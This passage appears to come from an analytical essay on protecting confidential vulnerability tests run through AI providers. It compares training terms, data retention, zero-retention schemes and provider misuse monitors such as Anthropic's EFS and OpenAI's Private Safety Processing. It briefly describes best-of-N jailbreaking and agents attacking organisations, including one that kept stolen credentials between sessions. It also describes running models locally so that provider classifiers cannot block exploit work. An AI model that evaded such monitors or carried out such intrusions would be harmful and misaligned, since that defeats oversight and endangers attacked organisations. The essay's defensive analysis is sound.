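A promise from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google doesn't bind anyone else. Heldt and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, whose developers are Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. A researcher who calls one of these models, or a DeepSeek model, through its developer's own API depends on that developer's terms. Other hosts and routing services may also handle the text, so the model's name alone doesn't show which promise applies. The presumption that Jacovi and colleagues proposed is sensible here. The researcher should assume that the flaw may end up in a training set unless every company that handles the text in readable form has agreed in writing not to train on it.

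### How a careful researcher can lose the protection

Free use is the clearest exception to promises not to train on customer data. Google uses prompts and responses from the unpaid Gemini API to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and human reviewers may read them. Google warns customers not to submit confidential information through the unpaid service.

Google has changed its definition of paid use, so it can be hard to tell whether a request counts as paid. Under the May 2024 terms, use counted as paid when Google charged for it. By 2025, all of a customer's use counted as paid once the customer had activated a billing account, even use within the free quota. Under the 2026 terms, API use is paid only if it goes through a cloud project with an active billing account. A researcher might have one project with billing and an older one without. If the harness uses the older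 project's key for the Ferrybox test, Google may train on the session, although the 2025 terms would apparently have protected it.

In the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, Google applies its paid data rules to free use. If a researcher in Zurich and a co-author in Boston both ran the Ferrybox test on free quota, Google's promise not to train on the data would cover only the researcher in Zurich.

Coding tools can run under two contracts. Claude Code falls under Anthropic's commercial terms when a business customer uses it through the API, and under its consumer terms when someone signs in with a Free, Pro or Max account. In 2025, Anthropic decided to train on consumers' new chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, as the journalist Hayden Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. This applies to paying subscribers too, because Pro and Max are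 consumer plans.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Codex. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, someone with an individual account can opt out of training, but a separate Codex setting governs training on "full environments". Changing the ChatGPT settings or using OpenAI's privacy portal doesn't change that setting. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase there, but an environment presumably includes the files the agent is working on, which for Ferrybox would be the faulty source code and the draft exploits.

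Feedback buttons and bug reports can make a session available for training, even from a business account. When one of Anthropic's commercial customers clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If an agent works on Ferrybox for 180 steps, writes an exploit and then refuses to run it, a researcher who clicks thumbs down to complain about the refusal also sends Anthropic the exploit.

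Anthropic removes the customer's identity from such feedback before using it. That protects the researcher's privacy but not the hospitals, because the exploit still works without a name attached. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected data sources unless it also appears in the conversation. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can disable the feedback buttons for everyone, which is safer than relying on each colleague to remember the rule.

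According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, business customers can give feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, only if their organisation's owner has allowed it. A user who then clicks thumbs down can send OpenAI the conversation so far, including uploaded files. Individual ChatGPT users need no such permission, and their feedback can put the whole conversation into training even if they have opted out.

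Some customers share much more in return for free use. OpenAI has offered free daily tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure use) to organisations that share their traffic since December 2024, according to its *Good News! Extended*. Eligible organisations can now receive up to 1 million tokens a day on one group of models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Only an owner can turn on sharing, for all projects or selected ones, so the person running a test may not know it is on. If the head of a laboratory turned on sharing for all projects in spring, a student's Ferrybox sessions in autumn would go to OpenAI for possible training.

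Under a separate offer for evaluators, OpenAI lets customers who share their evaluations run up to seven a week for free on its own evaluation service. This is a poor option for a secret test, because the customer has to share the test with OpenAI. OpenAI asks customers to leave confidential information out of anything they share, and it bars accounts with zero data retention from its data-sharing schemes. Anthropic's equivalent is the Development Partner Program, which a customer joins by changing a setting. Anthropic may then train on what that customer submits.

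An intermediary may also be able to consent on the researcher's behalf. OpenAI's promise in its standard business agreement is to the "Customer", the organisation that accepted the agreement. A researcher who uses another company's product built on OpenAI's API is only an end user. If the agreement is read this way, the company could share its traffic with OpenAI, including any Ferrybox sessions, and the researcher could object only under the company's own terms.

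### Conversations flagged as misuse

If a provider's filters flag a session in which an agent writes an exploit, whether the provider may train on that session depends partly on the type of account.

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on content flagged for safety review even after a user has opted out. If a researcher tested Ferrybox from a personal account and opted out, Anthropic could therefore still train on the session in which the agent wrote the exploit, if that session were flagged.

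It is less clear whether Anthropic trains on flagged content from business customers. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists the exceptions for these customers as the partner programme, feedback and other explicit opt-ins, but not flagged content. However, Anthropic's general account of how it trains its models includes inputs and outputs flagged for violating its usage policy among the sources of training data, without separating consumers from businesses. The general account probably covers all of Anthropic's products, with the narrower commercial promise taking precedence for business customers, but Anthropic could state this explicitly.

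OpenAI's terms let it use business customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve its services. Training a misuse classifier, a model that sorts conversations into acceptable and suspicious ones, could count as either. Google's terms raise a similar question. Google uses its logs of paid use only to detect and prevent policy violations and to make legal disclosures. A classifier detects violations, but it is also part of a product that Google has promised not to improve with this data.

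If the provider trained only a classifier on the session, the risk would be small, because a classifier returns a category or a score and nobody could easily extract the Ferrybox flaw from that. The risk would be greater if the provider used the session to teach its main model how to respond to such requests, because that model writes text and other customers can question it. Anthropic writes that it may use the same training material at more than one stage. A researcher who needs certainty should ask the provider to confirm in writing that the promise covers flagged conversations and safety models.

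### Google's limits on sharing preview output

Some providers' terms also restrict what the customer may do with a model's output. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, a customer may use a preview product only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose its output to a third party without Google's written permission. Read literally, this would prevent a researcher from sending the Ferrybox maintainers a patch written by a preview model.

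The exemptions remove most of the difficulty. Customers of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) are exempt when they use paid preview products or any of a list of named models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April 2026, Google Cloud exempted only twelve named models and had no general category for paid previews. Because the list changes, the researcher should check that the exact model is exempt before the test begins, to avoid discovering the restriction when there is already a patch that hospitals need.

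### What the promise covers, and for how long

In the May 2025 version of its standard agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas found the same wording in 2026. "Develop or improve" covers more than training, so OpenAI would presumably also break the promise if it used the Ferrybox flaw as a test case for its next model. It is less clear whether "Services" includes an experimental model that OpenAI never sells.

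In its version for US government buyers, OpenAI also promises not to use the content for commercial advantage, or "to train any models" except for the customer's own benefit. This closes the gap and suggests that OpenAI will accept stricter wording from an important enough buyer. A university laboratory may not have that influence, but it can ask for the same wording.

Anthropic's promise is clearer about models. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, the company may not train models on customer content. That doesn't obviously stop an employee from turning a flaw from that content into an internal test, though other clauses, such as a duty of confidentiality, might.

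The wording has also changed over time. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) contained the promise without the exception for customers who agree. The later version is no worse for customers who share nothing, but whether the promise applies now depends on their settings. OpenAI can also make changes outside the main agreement. It updated its *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November, and these override a customer's agreement where the two conflict. Anthropic gives thirty days' notice of changes to its commercial terms and promises to email customers about updates. Researchers would do well to save a dated copy of every relevant document and a record of the account's settings on the day of the test.

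A provider's promise about test data has to last as long as the provider holds the data. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lists the clauses that still apply after a customer leaves, and the list omits both the promise about customer content and the confidentiality clause. Instead, OpenAI must delete the customer's content within thirty days, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed that it may. It may also keep abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. One clause that still applies gives OpenAI only the rights it needs to deliver the service, so a former customer could still object to later training. But a researcher who closed their account after the Ferrybox test would have a weaker argument about anything OpenAI had kept.

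### What a customer could claim after a breach

Suppose a later OpenAI model could describe the Ferrybox flaw, and the researcher could somehow prove that OpenAI had trained on the test session. Under the May 2025 agreement, the two sides would first try to settle informally, then go to binding arbitration. OpenAI's total liability would be limited to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully. Under that limit, a researcher who had spent $3,000 in that period could recover at most $3,000.

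If the breach also violated the confidentiality clause, the researcher could claim for indirect losses, which the agreement normally excludes, but the same cap would apply. The researcher could also seek an order to prevent further disclosure. This might help if only a few people had learned of the flaw, but it would come too late if an attacker had already copied the exploit.

The hospitals would suffer most of the harm, but they aren't parties to the agreement, so any claim they had against OpenAI would have to rest on general law. The customer must compensate OpenAI for third-party claims related to customer content, so OpenAI might try to pass the cost of a hospital's claim to the researcher. Another clause makes the customer responsible for having all the permissions needed to submit the material. A researcher who learned about the Ferrybox flaw from a colleague in confidence may not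 have those permissions.

Providers promise even less for early-access products. Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services under the May 2025 agreement and doesn't warrant that content in them will be secure. This matters to security researchers because developers may offer new capabilities in preview first. Programmes that give approved users access to particular models can add further terms. Heldt and colleagues ran one experiment through such a programme, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, so terms beyond the standard API terms may have applied to that experiment.

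### What auditors check

Auditors can examine a provider's internal operations in ways that customers can't. Independent auditors have evaluated the design and effectiveness of OpenAI's security policies, procedures and controls, and business customers may request the latest report once a year. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports, for which outside accountants test whether a company's controls worked over several months.

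Such an audit might establish who could open stored customer prompts and whether staff followed the access rules. It could also cover the control that separates business customers' data from training data, if the company included that control in the audit's scope. But auditors test procedures and samples of records. They don't search a finished training set for one customer's conversation, so a clean report doesn't rule out an isolated mistake. A customer has to read the report to learn whether the auditors examined the separation of training data. OpenAI treats its reports as confidential, so a researcher generally can't quote one in a paper. OpenAI also doesn't subject its beta services to the same auditing.

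### Why the promise is still worth having

Providers have reasons to keep their word beyond the small sums a customer could recover. A single Ferrybox session is worth almost nothing as training data. Companies send these providers source code and legal documents under the same terms, and many would leave if they learned that a provider had trained on that material. The liability cap limits each claim, but thousands of customers could bring one, and an arbitrator might well regard deliberate training as wilful misconduct, which removes the cap. To break the promise secretly, a provider would also need the engineers who prepared the data to stay silent.

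OpenAI's offer of free tokens to customers who share their traffic is also weak evidence that it doesn't secretly train on everyone else's, because the offer would be odd if it did. Jacovi and colleagues' assumption that actors are sincere is somewhat plausible too, since a developer that trains on evaluators' tests loses a reliable measure of its own progress.

All this makes a deliberate breach unlikely, but it does less to prevent accidents. An engineer might copy the wrong folder into a training set, or a software bug might override a customer's setting, and the provider might never notice. If a researcher uses a paid business account and hasn't opted into data sharing or submitted feedback, such a mistake is probably the most likely way for the Ferrybox flaw to enter the training data. On a personal account with default settings, the flaw could enter without any mistake, because those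 settings give the provider permission to train on the user's data.

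## What providers store and who may read it

A non-training term doesn't stop a provider from storing a working Ferrybox exploit, so the researcher also needs to know how long the provider keeps it and who can read it. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their rules on retention and access in 2026, largely under pressure from banks and other big customers. Security researchers share the banks' concern but usually have less influence, and their work looks more suspicious.

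### What OpenAI keeps by default

OpenAI stores API text in two places: the abuse-monitoring log and what it calls application state. Application state is the data a feature must keep to work, such as an uploaded file.

By default, OpenAI logs the use of every API feature and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts and responses, along with the results of the classifiers that screened them. OpenAI may keep logs longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. The exception for preventing harm might well cover a session that produces a working attack on hospital software.

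Chat Completions normally keeps no application state, but the Responses API keeps each response for at least 30 days unless the request sets the "store" parameter to false. A researcher who uses the Responses API with its default setting therefore creates a second copy of the Ferrybox session, which falls under separate rules.

Other endpoints keep data until the customer deletes it, including files, batches (for processing many requests together), evals (for scoring a model's answers) and agents, which look convenient for a large test. If a student uploads the Ferrybox source code in March and forgets to delete it, OpenAI may still have the file in December. Anyone who stole the laboratory's API key might be able to retrieve it without breaking into OpenAI. The student can avoid this by setting an expiry date on the upload.

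### What zero data retention removes, and what it leaves

OpenAI offers two stricter arrangements, both of which require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files, but the API's storage features still work normally. OpenAI therefore still stores a copy of each response for a month if a customer with this arrangement uses the Responses API with default settings.

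Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes the same content from the logs and also forces "store" to false on the two main endpoints, even if the request sets it to true. It doesn't change the endpoints that keep data until deletion, so a researcher with ZDR who submits the Ferrybox tasks as a batch, perhaps to save money, is still storing them with OpenAI. OpenAI's documentation lists which endpoints are eligible for ZDR, and a researcher can check the harness against it in a few minutes.

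Each project can inherit its organisation's setting, choose its own or turn the controls off, so a university with ZDR may have an old project without it.

Some short-lived copies remain even on eligible endpoints. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work. It stores background-mode responses on disk for roughly ten minutes. An intruder would need access to the right system before the copy is deleted, so both are a much smaller risk than a 30-day log. OpenAI also retains images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it is legally required to report them.

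OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It has two arrangements for such cases. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and nobody at the company reviews it unless the law requires them to. Safety Retention applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep any content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may read it.

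A laboratory that has spent a month generating exploits seems a plausible candidate for Safety Retention. It can stop testing before the change takes effect if the written notice reaches someone who knows about the test. If the notice goes to the university's purchasing office, the student running Ferrybox sessions may never hear of it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR from its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days since 9 June, on every platform that offers them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's agent platform, the retained copy stays with the cloud company. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists six models: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the corresponding Mythos versions. Each Fable model shares its underlying model with a Mythos counterpart but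 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Older Claude models keep their existing arrangements, so researchers who want ZDR for Claude are limited to those models.

This was a unilateral change for customers who had negotiated ZDR. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that using one of the new models voided a zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. A researcher who had promised the Ferrybox maintainers in May that no AI company would store the flaw could have broken that promise in June by selecting the newest model.

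By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive a record of accesses. In a Ferrybox test, that record would allow the researcher to find out that someone had read the session and speed up the patch.

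Anthropic automatically deletes the content after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave the purpose of retention as "for trust and safety purposes". The current wording, "to support our safety work", is slightly looser and might cover research as well as detecting misuse.

### The argument over retention

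Anthropic justifies the rule by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that discards each prompt after checking it can't detect the repetition. The same applies to espionage campaigns split into many harmless-looking tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an agent attacked roughly 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials between sessions.

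Customers objected that they had their own confidentiality obligations. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives some of the reasons. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some rules also limit who may see particular material, such as privileged legal documents, and don't permit Anthropic's reviewers to see it. A researcher who has agreed with the Ferrybox maintainers on exactly who may know about the flaw faces a similar restriction.

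Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report from August in which Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. The company still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI, the main competitor, did not follow Anthropic. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and presented it as a way to keep offering ZDR. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's premise that attacks can span many requests. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security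 tools can detect. The two companies disagreed about whether the provider needs to hold readable text to connect those conversations.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a system of its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and offered eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models until EFS was ready. It said it had worked on the plan with more than 100 customers, including many of the largest US banks.

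Three weeks after calling retention essential, Anthropic had a design, EFS, in which the customer could hold the data. Anthropic kept its technical claim, since somebody still stores the traffic for a period under EFS, but the design weakens the case for storing it at Anthropic.

### How the new designs work

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, describes OpenAI's implementation guide. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record. OpenAI's automated systems examine related records together, and its staff receive only the category and severity of any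 alert, while the customer receives the full alert.

An agent session is much more likely than a single question to leave such a record. Suppose the rule sampled 1% of requests at random. In the 200-step run described earlier, 190 requests contained the faulty Ferrybox file, so the chance that the system would store at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^190 ≈ 85%

The 1% is only an assumption, and the classifiers would probably select some of these requests anyway. A researcher using ZDR with Private Safety Processing should therefore expect a copy of the flaw to appear in the university's cloud account. The customer isn't allowed to set its storage to delete these records before the 30 days end, so the researcher can't just delete the copy when the test is over.

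EFS similarly uses automated systems to analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, while the stored data stays in the customer's cloud account. Pogorelec explains that a detection produces a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, and Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy of the conversation once it has moved to the customer's storage. Anthropic does not use EFS data to train models or classifiers, whereas its general terms are unclear on this point.

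Anthropic says less than OpenAI about what its staff receive from monitoring. It sends flags to the customer, but its usage policy and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so Anthropic presumably receives some of the monitoring results too. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards within its own environment.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options under EFS. Customer-owned storage puts the Ferrybox session in the university's account, but the university must also select fully automated review to be sure that nobody at Anthropic will read it.

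| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who at the provider may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI's log, up to 30 days or longer in some cases | Staff |
| OpenAI ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage, selected exchanges for 30 days | Nobody; staff see the category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI Private Retention | OpenAI's encrypted log | Nobody, unless the law requires review |
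| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged content | Staff |
| Anthropic covered models, default | Anthropic or the cloud company, 30 days or longer if flagged | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic temporary ZDR, Fable models only | No stored copy | Nobody |
| Anthropic EFS with all three options | Customer's storage | Nobody; flags go to the customer |

Both designs keep people at the provider from reading the text, but the provider's software must still read it, first to run the model and then to look for patterns. Customers can't easily confirm that the software does only that. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, discusses OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible, since security products have relied on derived signals for a generation, but sees verification as the hard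 part. Gogia also says that ZDR moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

Under EFS, the customer is responsible for staffing the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If a Ferrybox run at a university raises an alert, the central security team may open the stored session to investigate, and several people outside the agreed circle will then have seen an exploit for hospital software. The researcher can reduce this risk by warning the team beforehand and arranging for one named person to handle such alerts.

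Limiting human review by the provider also creates a risk for everyone else. A human reviewer at the provider can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the customer is the attacker, sending them the details of an alert accomplishes nothing, and the provider is left with its automated enforcement and, in OpenAI's case, the alert's category and severity. Providers can respond by restricting these arrangements to vetted customers, but that makes them harder for small, little-known laboratories to get.

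### How far the rollout had got by December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's current documentation describes ZDR with Private Safety Processing as available. Customers still need approval for ZDR itself and must set up the storage.

EFS entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). According to Bonifacic (2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*), it lets enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. It works on Anthropic's own platform, that platform's AWS version, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. Anthropic's lower liability limit for beta services presumably applies to EFS.

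The temporary ZDR offer continues alongside the beta and now includes Fable 5.2. It covers a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, for example over misuse. It doesn't list any Mythos model. Fable's extra safeguards can block exploit work, so a researcher measuring the underlying model's full ability to attack Ferrybox would rather test Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners. Those partners would need to ask whether they can use EFS with Mythos, or accept the 30-day rule.

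### Why security tests attract reviewers

A single request for an exploit already resembles misuse. A full Ferrybox test closely resembles the sequence in Houze's example, because the agent looks for a weakness and may then try to get past the server's defences. Repeated runs strengthen the resemblance, because a researcher estimating a success rate might give the agent the same task 50 times with slightly different hints, which could look like best-of-N jailbreaking to a monitor.

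Forrester reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions. That average covers all customers, most of whom are not writing exploits, so the rate for security tests must be far higher. When the safeguards intervene, they can block the request or pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user. If Opus 4.8 answers some of the requests, the test no longer measures Fable 5 alone. Either intervention also shows that a classifier has reacted to the session, although a block doesn't necessarily lead to human review.

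Anthropic exempts flagged content from its 30-day deletion and gives flagging as an example of when a reviewer may open a conversation. In 2025 its privacy pages said it could keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years. If that period still applies, a flagged Ferrybox session from a January test could remain in storage long after the maintainers had planned to publish. The exploit is the part of the session most likely to trigger a flag, so Anthropic may keep the most dangerous text the longest.

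Customer-held storage prevents most of this but doesn't prevent enforcement. OpenAI can use a safety signal to decide whether to act against an account, without seeing the content that produced the signal. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations. A researcher suspended halfway through a test might therefore have to choose between losing the remaining runs and showing OpenAI the exploit that the arrangement was meant to keep from it. The researcher might avoid that choice by agreeing on a contact at the provider before the test and describing the test in general terms, without naming the software.

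### Cyber-access programmes

Both companies run programmes that relax some safeguards for verified security professionals. Approval makes a model less likely to refuse requests, but it may not change what the provider stores.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as sorting vulnerability reports and validating patches. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and covers exploit development. Only approved organisations can apply for Red. For Ferrybox, the repair half of a test fits Blue and the attack half fits Red.

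OpenAI states that Daybreak doesn't grant ZDR by default and that the two approvals are separate. An organisation with both must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, in a project with ZDR. Running their experiment through Daybreak Blue therefore didn't automatically protect Heldt and colleagues against logging, though they may have had a separate ZDR agreement.

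Independent researchers have fewer options. An individual can apply only for Blue and needs an eligible paid plan. Axios notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover the Plus and Pro plans that individuals buy. Someone who found the Ferrybox flaw at home and joined Daybreak with a Plus account would get a model that refuses fewer requests, but OpenAI would store their data as it does for any other consumer account.

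Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, to have fewer of their legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic's rules for covered models don't exempt program members, so a verified researcher who wants to test Fable 5.2 without leaving text at Anthropic must qualify for EFS or the temporary ZDR offer like any other customer.

### Court orders

A court can suspend a provider's deletion period. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to consumer ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted, and to ordinary API traffic. OpenAI told customers that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with ZDR, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open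 the preserved data.

OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court ended the obligation, effective 26 September. OpenAI resumed its normal deletion schedule for new data but kept the data it had preserved from April to September.

A researcher who tested Ferrybox through the ordinary API on 1 May 2025 would have expected the log to be deleted by the end of the month, but OpenAI would still have had it in the autumn, with no set date for deletion. The researcher would have done nothing to cause this, and no contract with OpenAI could have prevented it. Only ZDR would have helped, because there would have been no log to preserve.

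Preservation alone doesn't give the other side access, but later rulings in the same litigation did. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts, so it shouldn't include API tests, but it could include a vulnerability report that somebody had pasted into ChatGPT. A confidentiality order would bind the lawyers and their experts, and they are unlikely attackers, but they are still outside the group approved to see the report.

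The newer designs change who might receive such an order. If the Ferrybox records are in the university's cloud account, a court would probably direct its order to the university. The researcher would at least know about it and could ask the judge to protect the material until the maintainers had released a patch.

### Breaches

An accidental exposure at DeepSeek shows what an intruder could find in a provider's logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories in plain text and secret API keys. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz alerted the company, but it is unknown whether anyone else had found it first. If one of those chats had contained the Ferrybox exploit, anyone who found the database could have copied and used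 it the same day.

A breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company whose software OpenAI used on the website for its API, exposed less. In November 2025 an attacker copied data that included the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some API customers. OpenAI said the data included no prompts, responses, passwords or API keys.

Nobody could reconstruct a vulnerability from that list, but an attacker could use it to choose whom to deceive. An email that appears to come from OpenAI and quotes the right account identifier might persuade a researcher to enter a password, and the attacker could then read any files and conversations still in the account. OpenAI now blocks this attack for individual Daybreak users by requiring them to register a physical security key and disabling password sign-in on their accounts. But anyone who finds an API key left in a script can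 use it without signing in, so researchers should still delete stored files and replace the key when a test ends.

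## Running the model locally, and what can still leak

A researcher who runs the model on their own hardware doesn't send the flaw to a provider, so they avoid the provider's logs, reviewers and training terms. This works only with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds). The agent can still send the flaw elsewhere through its tools.

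### What changes on the researcher's own hardware

If the model runs on a server in the laboratory, the Ferrybox source code and the draft exploits travel only between that server and the harness. No outside company stores a copy of the conversation that its staff could read, a court could order it to preserve, or an engineer could add to a training set by mistake.

A locally run model also stays the same from one test to the next. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that changes to proprietary services limit how exactly anyone could repeat their runs. Customers of a hosted service may not even know which model answered. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, give the example of a dishonest host that answers with a cheaper model in place of an expensive one. A researcher who keeps the weights and the software that runs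 them can test exactly the same model two years later. The model's training data cannot include any flaw in code written after the download.

Local use also avoids the provider's filters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff first sent records of the attack to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploits. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data left the company. The developer of an open-weight model can still train it to refuse requests, but no outside classifier will block the session halfway through or pass it to a weaker model.

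A researcher who runs the model locally takes over the job of protecting the data, which a large provider gives to a full-time security team. A shared university server may have a forgotten administrator account and nightly backups to a third party's cloud. The Ferrybox exploit would be just as useful to an intruder who stole it from that server as to one who stole it from a provider's log.

### Hardware and effort

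The strongest open-weight models need expensive machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one Nvidia DGX B300, a server with eight high-end processors. On the previous generation of Nvidia hardware, it needs at least 16 processors. Few university laboratories own either system.

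Setting up the software also takes work. When Moonshot released the weights in July, Kimi K3 ran only in vLLM's prepackaged images, because it depended on unfinished versions of several other programs. The suggested start-up command includes an option that lets code supplied with the model run on the server. A researcher would do well to download and read that code, then disconnect the server from the internet before copying the Ferrybox files onto it.

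A slow server can lower a model's score when the test has a time limit. vLLM reports that Kimi K3, running on 16 processors, generates 118 tokens a second for one user, or 370 when a smaller model drafts text for it to check. Under the three-hour limit that Heldt and colleagues used, the agent could generate at most about 1.3 million tokens at the lower speed and 4 million at the higher. A researcher can correct for this by limiting tokens instead of hours. Z.ai similarly adjusted the time limit to each model's speed when it tested GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of exploit writing, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

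Smaller or compressed models cost less. A reader commented under Hugging Face's report that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks, Nvidia's desktop AI computers, with enough room for forensic work. That would presumably require a compressed version. Compression can reduce a model's ability, so the score would apply only to the version the researcher ran. Licences are a smaller obstacle. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 25 August under terms close to the permissive MIT licence, apart from one clause with a $10 billion threshold.

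### Closed models and the scores by model

The main drawback for evaluators is that they can't test closed models, such as Claude and GPT, this way. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives their owners a strong incentive to control who can access the weights. Evaluators likewise want to control who can see the test. The weights and the test have to be on the same machine, and with a closed model that machine normally belongs to the developer.

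How much an evaluator loses by testing only open-weight models depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. The scores on nonpublic flaws in the study by Heldt and colleagues give a rough indication of that gap.

| Model and harness | Comparisons | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 10 | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 9 | 0.593 | 0.315 |
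| Qwen3.8 Max, OpenCode | 10 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 9 | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 10 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| OpenAI model through Daybreak Blue, Codex | 10 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenCode | 10 | 0.044 | 0.217 |

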